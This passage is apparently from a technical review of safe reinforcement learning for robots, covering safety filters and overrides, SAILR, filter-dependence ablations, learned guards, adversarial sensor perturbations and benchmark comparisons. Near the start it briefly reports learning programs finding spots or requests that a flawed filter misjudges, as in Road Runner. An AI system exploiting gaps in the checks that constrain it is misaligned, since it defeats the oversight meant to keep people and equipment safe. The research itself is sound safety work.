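The last row differs from the first only in the recorded action. If the learner records requests, the override becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning learns that requesting "fast" rarely brings any reward. Langlois and Everitt point out that this only works if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state, and not on other features of the policy, such as its behaviour in other states.

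One advantage of an algorithm that ignores overrides is that it has no incentive to get around them. An algorithm that maximises return under the filter may steer the robot to places where the filter intervenes less, or find requests that the filter wrongly accepts. This incentive is useful when the filter is reliable, because only safe requests get through, but with a flawed filter it leads to failures like the one in Road Runner, where the learning program found a spot that the Blocker misjudged.

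But the best policy for a world without the filter avoids accidents only if the reward penalizes them heavily enough. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require the robot to execute every action in every state again and again, which a reliable filter prevents. In the warehouse, Q-learning's estimate for "fast" reaches 5 points only because the filter lets one request in a hundred through. If the filter blocked every request, the estimate would never change from its initial value. The theorems also assume a finite table of states and actions, whereas most robots use neural networks.

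### Ending the attempt at the first override

SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, is designed to learn a policy that is safe with or without the filter. It needs a backup policy, such as braking, and an estimate of the probability that the robot will fail if it takes a given action once and then follows the backup policy. It then subtracts the probability of failure if the robot follows the backup policy immediately. If the difference, called the *advantage*, exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

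For the carriage 0.30 m from the wall, coasting raises the probability of a crash from 0 to 1, so SAILR intervenes. If the carriage had coasted for one step, the crash would be unavoidable. No action would then change the probability of a crash, so SAILR would leave the policy in control. A filter with a fixed limit on the risk itself, like the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, would reject every action there, even though intervening could no longer help.

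The learner's record of the attempt ends at the override, although the robot continues under the backup policy. In the record, the learner receives a reward of −1 and moves to an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and where it receives no reward. The learner therefore loses one point plus everything it could have earned later. SAILR then trains the policy with an ordinary algorithm for problems without constraints.

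The resulting guarantees depend on three numbers. P is the probability that the policy chosen for comparison, such as the best safe one, would trigger an override. The penalty is p, and ε is how far the learned policy falls short of the highest possible return in the penalised problem. Then

loss of return ≤ (p + 1/(1 − γ)) × P + ε

failure probability without the filter ≤ failure probability with the filter + ε/p

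Both failure probabilities are discounted, so later failures count less. With the filter, the probability is at most the estimate for the backup policy plus (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where σ allows for errors in the estimates and η is the threshold. At γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to this bound.

Removing the filter can make the guarantee useless. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. If the learner ends up one point short of the best policy, then ε/p is 1 with the standard penalty, and the second inequality holds even if the robot fails every time. A penalty of 100 would reduce this term to 0.01. For P = 5%, it would also raise the first term of the possible loss from about 5 points to 10, and it could make learning harder, which might change ε.

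The proof also requires the filter to allow at least one action in every state. Otherwise the robot can reach a state where any action will be overridden, and the best policy may still lead there if the rewards along the way outweigh the penalty. SAILR's rule always meets this condition if η isn't negative, but simpler rules may not.

The experiments used two simulated robots and compared SAILR with CPO and two primal-dual methods, one of which also filtered actions with a learned critic. The first robot, a point robot, earned rewards for moving fast around a circle that was partly out of bounds. All three versions of SAILR earned higher returns than the other methods and were safer, both during training and after the filter was removed. The second robot, a two-legged runner called half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On this task, SAILR had orders of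 magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods, and its final performance was comparable to CPO's.

One version of the filter for the half-cheetah used a simple rule that predicted the height only one step ahead. There were no violations during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without the filter, probably because the rule left some states with no permitted action. The versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe on their own. Training without violations is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe without its filter. The half-cheetah's backup policy was a reset, which isn't available to a real running robot.

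### Switching the filter off after training

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested whether policies come to depend on a filter. ("Run time assurance" is an aerospace term for safety filters.) They trained 880 policies with PPO and SAC in simulation, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions without exceeding a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached. Some policies trained without a filter, either with or without a penalty for violations. The others trained with a filter, and the training data recorded either the requested action, the requested action with a penalty, or the executed action. The researchers then ran each trained policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

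The table shows how often PPO policies docked successfully. The filter simulated a backup controller and switched to it when necessary.

| Task and record | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, request | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, request with penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, request | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, request with penalty | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum task, policies trained on the actions they requested succeeded every time, with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes come to depend on the filter, and that this is partly due to chance because results differed between random seeds. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out.

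A policy can depend on a filter even if its success rate barely changes when the filter is removed. In two dimensions, the researchers also used a filter with a precomputed set of recoverable states. Policies trained on the actions they requested, without a penalty, docked in 85% of attempts with this filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke a speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps of an average attempt. Policies trained with the penalty did so in about 1 of 703 steps without the filter, and docked in 89% of attempts.

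Policies trained with a penalty for violations but no filter also broke the limits in only about one step per attempt, though they docked less often, in 68% of attempts. In this comparison, the policy seems to have learned to stay within the limits from the penalty, while the filter kept the spacecraft within them during training. Hamilton and colleagues rank a penalty without a filter first for the quality of the finished policy, but recommend using both if training itself has to be safe.

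Recording the executed action worked badly with PPO. Docking policies trained this way with the precomputed filter never succeeded, whether or not the filter stayed on after training. On the pendulum task, the filter had to intervene in about 28 of 200 steps, and without it the pendulum left its permitted range after 65 steps on average. SAC policies trained on executed actions kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with or without the filter. This would be expected because SAC is off-policy and can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose, while PPO is on-policy.

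### Replacement, projection and masking

The way the filter changes an action also matters. Krasowski and colleagues compared three methods, using the same set of recoverable states for each. *Replacement* substitutes a random safe action or a backup controller's action, *projection* picks the nearest safe action, and *masking* lets the policy choose only from safe actions, in this study by rescaling its actions. They tested five learning algorithms with ten seeds each on a simulated pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had to hover in place despite disturbances.

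All three methods prevented every violation. The table shows how often the filter still had to change the quadrotor's actions after training. Replacement here means using a random safe action instead.

| Recorded action | PPO, replacement | PPO, projection | TD3, replacement | TD3, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 23% | 47% | 12% | 26% |
| Request with penalty | 10% | 44% | 13% | 26% |
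| Executed action | 86% | 68% | 7% | 28% |
| Both | 41% | 57% | 6% | 28% |

Recording the executed action made PPO depend on the filter for most of its decisions, but slightly reduced overrides for TD3 with replacement. Projection needed more overrides than replacement in seven of the eight comparisons. One likely reason is action aliasing. Another, according to Krasowski and colleagues, is that projection puts the robot at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. For example, the carriage's only safe action after −0.95 is full braking.

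Replacement earned the highest average reward across the five algorithms. With either replacement or projection, recording the requested action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides. A constant penalty was enough, although the researchers warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

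Masking did well on the pendulum. On the quadrotor, it earned more reward than any other method when used with TD3 but was among the worst with PPO. The simple version tested can describe the safe actions only as a box centred on the full range of actions, so it may exclude many that are safe. A policy trained with rescaling can't simply run without it, because its outputs would then produce different accelerations.

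Both studies used small simulated systems, and Krasowski and colleagues measured overrides with the filter on, not accidents with it off. But both found that penalising overrides usually helps, and that the policy tends to learn more when the filter switches to a safe backup action than when it makes the smallest possible correction, even though switching is cruder.

### When the filter can come off

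*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) removes the filter from a Unitree G1 humanoid after training, because the robot has limited computing power and noisy sensors. During training in simulation, the filter, a control barrier function, corrects the policy's actions, and an extra reward term encourages the policy to request actions that need no correction. In a simulated navigation task, policies trained with only the filter did much worse once it was off, while those trained with the filter and the reward term still reached the goal. The real humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The paper's theorem covers motion with the filter, so the evidence for the policy on its own is experimental.

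Other researchers keep the filter and evaluate it together with the policy. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy through a learned filter, with no safety term in the task reward, and deploys the two together. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) argues that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without information about the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to satisfy the constraints. Depending on a filter therefore need not reduce performance while the filter stays in place, although no policy can make up for a filter that blocks good actions unnecessarily.

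Overrides may also become rarer without a separate penalty. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter heavily corrected a drifting vehicle's steering early in training but made fewer corrections later, and the vehicle learned faster than it did without the filter. Even when overrides become rarer, the remaining ones may still be important.

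A designer can test this before removing the filter. A run with no overrides would have gone the same way without the filter. So if the filter is reliable, the probability of an accident without it is at most the share of runs with at least one override. The designer can measure this share safely, with the filter on. If a fixed policy completes 3,000 independent runs without an override, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand would end in an accident without the filter under the same conditions.

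The share of overridden steps is much less informative. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being overridden, more than 99% of 100-step runs will contain at least one override. Many of these overrides may be unnecessary, because filters tend to be cautious, but only runs without the filter can show how many. Testers should do those runs in a simulator or somewhere else a failure does no harm, and count violations as well as successes.

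Removing the filter is defensible if the robot can't run it in use, the policy has passed such tests and the remaining risk is acceptable. A small walking robot on a padded floor could meet these requirements. A robot arm beside a person's hand probably couldn't, because the tests cover only the conditions in which they were run. If the robot can run the filter in use, removing it after a successful test gains little. A filter that almost never intervenes uses only computing time, and it still protects the robot if the surroundings change in ways the filter can detect.

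## What must be known in advance, and what happens when it is wrong

A filter that stays on after training protects the robot only if its designer has described the robot and its surroundings correctly. If the brakes wear, or somebody moves a shelf and forgets to update the map, the filter keeps approving actions based on the old description. Limits built into the action space have the same weakness. Penalties and cost budgets require far less information in advance but provide much weaker guarantees.

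In the talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Puze Liu, one of ATACOM's developers, asks how a method's level of safety relates to how much domain knowledge it requires. Liu sorts methods by whether the designer knows the constraints and the dynamics (how the robot and its surroundings respond to commands).

If the designer knows both the robot's dynamics and the constraints, as ATACOM requires, the robot can stay safe throughout training. If the designer knows only the dynamics, a computer has to learn the constraints from data, and safety during training is less certain. For example, a neural network can learn to estimate the distance to a person's body, but its estimates are poor far from the body. ATACOM's developers therefore gradually replace them with the distance to the body's centre as the robot moves away. Somebody still has to generate training data that cover the ways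 a person might move.

If the designer knows neither, the robot has to learn a safety critic from experience, and Puze Liu expects only the finished policy to be safe. One such critic estimates the probability that the rest of the run will be safe:

ψ(s, a) = (1 − γ)p + γp × E[ψ(s′, a′)]

Here p is the probability that the current state is safe, and γ is the probability that the run continues after each step. If both are 0.99 at every step, ψ is about 0.5, because a 1% risk per step adds up over runs that last a hundred steps on average. The method requires ψ to exceed a threshold, but first adds a bonus for actions whose safety is uncertain, because otherwise the robot would avoid whatever it hadn't tried. The robot learns more this way, but it does so by trying actions that may be dangerous.

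The table shows what a designer needs before the robot's first trial, and what each item contributes to safety.

| Needed in advance | Penalties and budgets | Demonstrations and practice | Built-in limits | Safety filters | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost signal | Yes | Only to learn about failures | No | Only if learned | A limit on the finished policy's average cost |
| Data | No | Yes | No | Only if learned | Fewer early failures, without a firm limit |
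| Constraints | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless learned | A limit that applies at every step |
| Dynamics | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless learned | A correct prediction of the next state |
| Backup controller | No | No | Sometimes, within the limits | Usually | A safe action at every later step |

A guarantee of safety at every step needs all three of the last items. Even a limit on average cost depends on a correct cost signal. If a contact sensor misses light touches, a policy can stay within the limit while repeatedly touching things.

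### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose the carriage's brakes have worn, so it can slow down by at most 1.6 m/s² instead of 2.0. The filter still calculates with 2.0. When the carriage is 0.30 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, the filter therefore approves an acceleration of −0.95 m/s². One step later, the carriage is 0.205 m from the wall and moving at 0.905 m/s. With good brakes, it could just stop in time. With the worn brakes it needs

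0.905² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.256 m

From then on the filter orders full braking, and the carriage hits the wall at about 0.4 m/s.

The first step doesn't reveal the fault, because even worn brakes can deliver 0.95 m/s² and the carriage moves exactly as predicted. The error appears only when the filter commands more than 1.6 m/s², and by then no command can prevent the crash.

The crash was already unavoidable at the start, because the worn brakes need 0.3125 m to stop the carriage from 1 m/s and it had 0.30 m. Full braking from the start would only have reduced the impact speed to 0.2 m/s. The induction argument for filters assumes that the starting state is recoverable, but the wrong number made the filter classify an unrecoverable state as recoverable.

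The remedy is to calculate with the weakest brakes the carriage might have. If they always deliver at least 1.6 m/s², the rule becomes

speed² / (2 × 1.6) ≤ distance left

The guarantee now holds for any brakes that deliver at least 1.6 m/s², but the carriage has to approach the wall more slowly. Its highest permitted speed at any given distance falls by about 11%, for example from 1.10 to 0.98 m/s at 0.30 m. The lower limit applies even when the brakes are perfect. If the designer could only be sure of 0.5 m/s², the permitted speed would be half the original.

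Better knowledge therefore makes the robot faster as well as safer. The operator could have the carriage brake hard every morning, far from the wall, and update the braking estimate. That test wouldn't account for oil spilled on the rail at noon, so the worst case should allow for weaker braking than the last measurement.

### An approximate model with a known error

A designer may know how wrong a model can be without knowing the dynamics exactly. Okawa and colleagues use a linear model, an upper bound on its error, and the mean and covariance of a normally distributed disturbance. For a simulated pendulum, their model leaves out gravity, and the error bound covers the largest effect gravity could have.

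The method predicts the next state and works out how much random exploration it can allow. For a single constraint, the condition is

√(e² + w²) ≤ (limit − prediction − model error) / z

Here e and w are the standard deviations that exploration and the disturbance, respectively, add to the next state. The number z comes from the normal distribution and depends on the required probability. It is about 1.64 for a probability of 95%.

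For example, suppose a joint's speed limit is 1 rad/s, the model predicts a speed of 0.8 and the prediction can be off by up to 0.05. That leaves a margin of 0.15, so the combined standard deviation of the disturbance and the exploration can be at most 0.091. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.05, the exploration can have one of about 0.076. If the model predicts 0.9 instead, the disturbance alone is too large. The robot then stops exploring and uses a conservative command calculated to keep the joint within the limit. If a disturbance pushes the joint over the limit anyway, the robot follows a short sequence of commands designed to bring it back.

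If the disturbance in the first case is twice as large as assumed, the risk of exceeding the limit rises from 5% to about 12%. This is milder than the carriage's failure, where a wrong number made a crash certain even though the carriage was supposed to be guaranteed to stop. But a normal distribution makes very large disturbances almost impossible, so it is a poor model of somebody bumping into the robot.

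The guarantee applies to each step separately, so a long run needs a very strict requirement per step, which leaves less room for exploration.

In simulations of the pendulum and a two-jointed arm, with ten runs of 100 episodes each, the method met the required probability at every step, while an earlier version that ignored disturbances did not. Both tests limited joint speeds, which a motor can change within one step. A limit on position is harder to enforce, because even full braking changes the carriage's position by only 1 cm in the first 0.1 seconds.

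### Limits learned from failures

Sometimes nobody can write down the constraints. CERES, an algorithm Pham and colleagues developed in 2018, lets the robot learn them. A neural network outputs linear limits on the action, and a quadratic program finds the nearest action within them, as in OptLayer. To train the network, the algorithm has to determine which past actions were safe.

It does this with a second policy, which learns only how to recover and starts from states that the main policy has visited. If the second policy survives for a set number of steps, the algorithm labels the action that led to its starting state, and the earlier actions in that attempt, as safe. If it fails several times, the algorithm labels that action and the later ones as unsafe.

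Coasting would leave the carriage 0.20 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s. The recovery policy would start from that state and crash every time, so the algorithm would label coasting as unsafe. With enough examples like this, the network could approximate the stopping-distance rule without any information about the brakes.

The labels can be too lenient or too strict. The coasting carriage hits the wall during the third step, so coasting would count as safe if the recovery policy had to survive only two steps. An unskilled recovery policy would make the limits too strict, because it would crash from states where a better one could recover.

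Early in training, the network has few examples and its limits are unreliable. Pham and colleagues therefore enforce the limits with a probability equal to the share of labelled actions that the network classifies correctly. At 70% accuracy, the limits don't apply in about three steps out of ten. The network always permits a minimum range of actions, even in states where no action is safe, so that the quadratic program has a solution.

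In simulated navigation tasks, CERES helped the robot earn higher rewards in fewer rounds of training. It also let the main policy learn without observing the obstacles, because the constraint network observed them. But Pham and colleagues report rewards, not collision counts, so their results don't show how many accidents the limits prevented. The method also has to return the robot repeatedly to dangerous states, which is easy in a simulator but mostly impractical on hardware.

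### Learned guards for a fixed policy

A designer can also train a guard for a fixed policy that already works. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, trained a critic that estimates the risk of a collision and a milder penalty for approaching an obstacle. If the risk is low, the guard lets the policy's action through. If it is moderate, the guard searches for a similar but safer action. If the risk is high and the robot is close to an obstacle, a recovery policy takes over.

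The table shows the share of simulated episodes with a collision and the share in which the robot completed its task.

| Task | Collisions, no guard | Collisions, guard | Success, no guard | Success, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm carrying an object over a wall | 94.0% | 13.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |

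The guard clearly reduced collisions without stopping the robot from working, but many collisions remained in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, an arm reaching past an obstacle had none in 100 episodes, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Both arm results come from a single training run. The simulator also supplied the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, so the guard didn't have to learn these.

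A bad system for overriding unsafe actions can be less safe than having none. In the large maze, the collision rate rose to 69.0% with Recovery RL, an existing method that switches to a recovery policy when a learned risk estimate is too high.

A guard's training data can also become misleading when the guard works, because each collision it prevents is recorded as a dangerous state with no collision after it. Chen and Nan warn that a critic trained on such records may gradually underestimate the danger. Their method keeps mixing in older recordings that include collisions, which should reduce the problem.

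A learned constraint, whether a guard or limits on the action, loses part of the guarantee because the induction argument requires the filter to be right about every action it passes. Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions per second, 5% of its policy's actions are dangerous and the guard misses one dangerous action in a thousand. The policy then proposes 3,600 dangerous actions per hour, and three or four get through. Lowering the guard's threshold would catch more, but nobody can calculate how low it has to be, since the guard's errors may be largest in situations that the data don't include.

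Testing doesn't restore the guarantee, because an engineer can test a learned rule only on samples. Keeping the policy fixed does remove one danger, because it then can't adapt to the guard's mistakes the way the learning program did in Road Runner.

### Errors in what the robot observes

A safety filter with correct constraints and dynamics can still fail if the robot misjudges its own state. Suppose the carriage's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 2 cm, and the filter starts full braking at the last permitted moment. The carriage then hits the wall at about 0.28 m/s, however fast it was approaching. The remedy is again to add a margin, here of at least 2 cm.

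A learned policy can react much more strongly to small errors. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), a different group from ATACOM's, tested this on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They trained policies with a PID Lagrangian method until these had almost no violations. Then they changed each observed value by at most 0.025 or 0.05, depending on the task, choosing the changes that would do the most harm.

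In one task, a car had to drive fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. Its average cost per episode rose from 0.16 to 184, while its reward rose from 561 to 625. An operator who monitored only the reward would have seen an improvement.

The reason is that, if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best policy for the constrained problem incurs as much cost as the limit allows and has no margin for error. An error that leads the robot towards higher reward then also leads it over the limit. Changes chosen to maximise the reward were often as harmful as changes chosen to maximise the cost.

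Liu and colleagues also proved a bound on the damage from a single wrong observation:

increase in expected cost ≤ 2Lε × C × (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here ε is the size of the error, and L measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with the observation. C is the highest cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 10 even if p is zero. A smoother policy has a smaller L and so a lower bound.

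Training on the harmful changes made the policies much more robust. The car's cost under the same kind of attack fell to almost zero, while its reward without errors dropped by about 10%, to 506. But the reward of a drone that had to fly in circles fell by more than half, from 707 to 310. Training with random noise instead was not enough, since the car's cost under attack was still 184.

These figures overstate the everyday risk because real sensor errors aren't chosen to do the most harm. Still, a camera mounted at a slight angle is off in the same direction at every step, and adding random noise is a poor way to test for that kind of error.

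### Contact, soft objects and people

Robots often lack the necessary knowledge for tasks that involve touching things. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys tasks that require sustained and changing contact, such as fitting a peg into a hole, sanding a surface or massaging a person. Avoiding an obstacle doesn't count as contact-rich, because the robot can do it without touching anything.

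Contact changes the dynamics abruptly. A tool moves freely, hits a surface, sticks to it and then slides, and each phase follows different equations. A barrier function that is valid before contact may be invalid afterwards. The designer may need a separate barrier function for each phase, and the robot has to recognise which phase it is in. This is difficult during an insertion, because the parts hide the hole from the camera.

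Contact force also depends strongly on position. Suppose a rigid arm presses against a surface that resists with 100 N per millimetre. If the surface is 1 mm closer than the model predicts, the arm presses with an extra 100 N. A limit on position therefore gives little protection against excessive force unless the designer knows the surface's location and stiffness very precisely.

For this reason, many robots use *impedance control*, which makes the arm yield like a spring with a damper. If the spring's stiffness is 1 N per millimetre, the same error adds only about 1 N. The designer can then use a less accurate model, but the arm follows its path less precisely, and a badly chosen stiffness can make it unstable or prevent it from doing its job. Zhang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a common way to adjust the stiffness and damping, often with a limit on the force.

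Soft objects are harder still, because no short list of numbers describes a crumpled towel the way a single angle describes the position of a door. The robot can neither observe the towel's state fully nor predict how it will move. Simulators are also least accurate for deformation, friction and tight clearances, so learning the limits in simulation is risky. Large pretrained models don't supply the missing knowledge, because the internet has plenty of text and images but hardly any measurements of contact forces or of contacts that went wrong. Even if such a model correctly concludes that the robot shouldn't press on a painted surface, the arm may still press too hard, so a separate controller has to limit the force.

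A robot that works with people must also handle unpredictable behaviour. Somebody receiving a massage may tense up or turn over, which changes the position and stiffness of the surface the robot touches. In rehabilitation, the robot and the patient are physically coupled, so to remain stable the controller has to estimate how strongly the patient's limb resists.

One option is to limit the energy the robot can put into its movements. A controller can keep an energy budget, often called an *energy tank*, and restrict motion when the budget runs out. This caps the force of an impact without having to predict what the person will do. But a push that is harmless to a shoulder can injure an eye, so the designer still has to specify where the robot may touch a person and how hard.

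## What direct comparisons between the families show

A designer who knows the constraints and the dynamics could use any of the three families. The choice then depends on how much work the robot gets done with each and how often it still breaks a rule. In the most informative comparisons from 2026, policies that used a safety filter during and after training did best on both measures. But the filters usually started with a model of the robot, or with practice that the competing methods didn't get, so part of their lead comes from better information.

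### What a fair test has to report

A test should count violations both during training and with the finished policy. The two counts can differ completely, as in SAILR's half-cheetah experiment, where one filter prevented every violation in training but left a policy that was unsafe without it. The test should also report the return or success rate, because a robot can avoid collisions by standing still. If there is a filter, the number of interventions helps readers judge how much the policy itself has learned. Readers also need to know what each method received in advance, such as a map, a braking limit, recordings of accidents or a million steps of practice in a simulator.

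The violation count also depends on which rules it includes. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a filter, a penalty and a Lagrangian method on the same simulated systems. On a tracking task with a two-dimensional quadrotor, the filtered learner had 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for the penalty and 24.5 for the Lagrangian method. On a three-dimensional quadrotor, the filter left out some of the limits that the test scored, and the filtered learner broke those limits about as often as a learner without protection. A penalty or a budget can easily cover such limits because it needs only a signal that the robot has exceeded one.

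### Safety Gym and its successors

According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), numerical results generally can't be compared directly across papers because researchers use different tasks, constraints and measures. On the tasks that overlap, mostly pole balancing and two-dimensional quadrotor control, papers on filters typically report violation rates at or near zero in use, while papers on penalties report 1 to 10%.

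Shared benchmarks allow closer comparisons. The best known is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. In its tasks, a point-like robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The robot incurs a cost if it enters a hazard zone or touches a vase or a moving obstacle.

Safety Gym has no robot arm. Kovač and Farkaš (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm*, tried to add one but ran into software problems, so they built a similar task in another simulator. In their pilot experiment, a Lagrangian method slowed the arm's learning but lowered its average cost from 17.6 to 11.9 when the policy commanded the hand, and from 23.8 to 17.0 when it commanded the joints.

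Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, has more tasks and robots, and some of its scenarios involve several robots at once. *HASARD* (2025) also describes Safe-Control-Gym, which disturbs the motion of simulated poles and quadrotors and is useful for preparing policies for real hardware.

The newest of these benchmarks, *CRAX*, runs entirely on a graphics processor. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used it to complete hundreds of training runs in two weeks, which they estimate would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. The extra speed let them measure how much chance affects a comparison. With two random seeds per method, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean score in each direction. With three seeds it extended 40%, and with five it extended 22%.

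Tuning affects results as much as chance does. On one task, Tomilin and colleagues changed a general learning setting unrelated to safety, and the rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them past the previous leader. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the return of a Lagrangian baseline with a cost limit of zero fell from 817 to 206 as the step size for its multiplier rose from 0.01 to 0.15. Tuning a new method carefully while leaving its competitors at their default settings can therefore change the ranking.

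*CRAX* compares seven safe learning methods, but all of them belong to objective manipulation, so the benchmark can't rank the families. No method was best in all 24 settings. A Lagrangian method stayed within the cost limit in 96% of settings but was the best safe method in only two. A method that raises its penalty after violations was the best in eight but stayed within the limit in only 71%. A method with a fixed penalty stayed within the limit in 50%. The benchmark also counts a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25 per episode, which is far too lenient for a robot arm next to a person.

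### Filters against penalties and budgets

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested two filters on Safety-Gymnasium's car, with five seeds per method. Both filters used a backup policy from earlier training in the simulator. One used model predictive shielding, with a full stop as the safe end state, and prevented every violation while the car learned its task. The other used a learned risk estimate and allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. The filtered policies' final returns matched or exceeded those of CPO and the unfiltered learner.

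The length of training affected this result. On the task of driving to a goal, CPO had a much lower return after 100,000 steps, but it caught up when it was trained until it converged. The violation counts cover only the car's training on its task, not the earlier training of the filters.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test that includes methods from all three families. It compares six existing methods and the paper's own, AutoSafe, on four simulated systems. The table shows averages over five seeds for the two most complex systems.

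| Method | Quadrotor: return | Quadrotor: violations | Four-legged robot: return | Four-legged robot: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.6 | 2,437 | 602 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 0.0 | 262,756 | 18 | 17,825 |
| Penalty near the safety boundary | 0.1 | 8,391 | 409 | 2,082 |
| Learned addition to a safe controller | 0.4 | 1,259 | 1,494 | 523 |
| Learned blend with a safe controller | 89 | 47,150 | 477 | 961 |
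| Control barrier function | 132 | 877 | 13 | 17,502 |
| Switch to a backup controller | 17.5 | 50 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |

AutoSafe mixes the requested action with a backup controller's action:

executed action = (1 − λ) × requested action + λ × backup action

The backup controller's weight λ is zero well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its boundary. Suppose the carriage's policy requests +1 m/s² and the backup requests full braking at −2 m/s². With λ at 0.7, the carriage brakes at 1.1 m/s², and the policy's random exploration shrinks to 30% of normal. Averaging two actions can be dangerous near an obstacle, but at the boundary the backup controller acts alone.

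The two filters in the table differ from each other more than the families do. On the four-legged robot, the control barrier function had nine times as many violations as no protection, while switching to a backup controller almost eliminated them. On the quadrotor, AutoSafe had a far higher return than the switching filter, although both used the same kind of backup controller. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to abrupt interventions, which disrupt learning. On the four-legged robot, the difference between the two methods' returns is well within the variation between seeds.

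The comparison favours methods with a model, because AutoSafe and the switching filter started with a backup controller calculated from the robot's dynamics, while the Lagrangian method had to learn what was unsafe from its own violations. AutoSafe also trained a real cart with a pole in three runs, but no competing method did the same.

### Adding the filter afterwards

A designer can train a policy with a penalty and add a filter only at deployment, but the policy may then perform its task less well. In *SAGE* (2026), adding a filter to robots that carry a payload reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per 1,000 steps, but the success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. Training the policy to work with the filter raised success to 71.0% and lowered collisions further, to 0.5. *FAITH* also reports lower returns when the policy doesn't train through its filter. However, *Safe Execution of RL Policies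 Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a filter that needs no retraining and substantially reduced violations on an arm and a humanoid, with no measurable loss of normal performance.

*Turning Safety into Competence* makes the most direct comparison, because it gives the competing methods the same filter. Two simulated four-legged robots race to opposite ends of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter comes from earlier training against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The table shows averages over five training seeds.

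| Training method | Safe, no filter | Safe, filter added | Won, no filter | Won, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 84.2% | 87.6% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Penalty | 75.9% | 89.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| CPO | 65.3% | 84.3% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| Lagrangian | 69.1% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 44.6% |
| With the filter throughout | – | 90.0% | – | 76.5% |

Adding the filter made the penalty and Lagrangian policies about as safe as the policy that had trained with it, but hardly helped them win. They kept selecting unsafe actions, and the filter's interventions disrupted their play. The filter therefore accounts for most of the safety here, while most of the success comes from training with it. In a second version of the game, with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter lowered the win rate of the policy whose episodes ended at a violation from 68.1% to 46.0%.

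A real Unitree Go2 then played the second version against a person. It played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender with each method, and the competing methods had no filter.

| Training method | Rounds without a violation | Rounds in which the robot succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| With the filter throughout | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| CPO | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
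| Penalty | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

CPO's ten safe rounds were all in defence, where the robot moved passively and never stopped the attacker. The robot broke a rule in every attacking round. The difference between 17 and 14 safe rounds could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 17 and 8 probably isn't. Even the best policy broke a rule in three rounds out of 20, because the learned filter only approximates the perfect one in the paper's proof.

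### Recovery RL: learning from staged accidents

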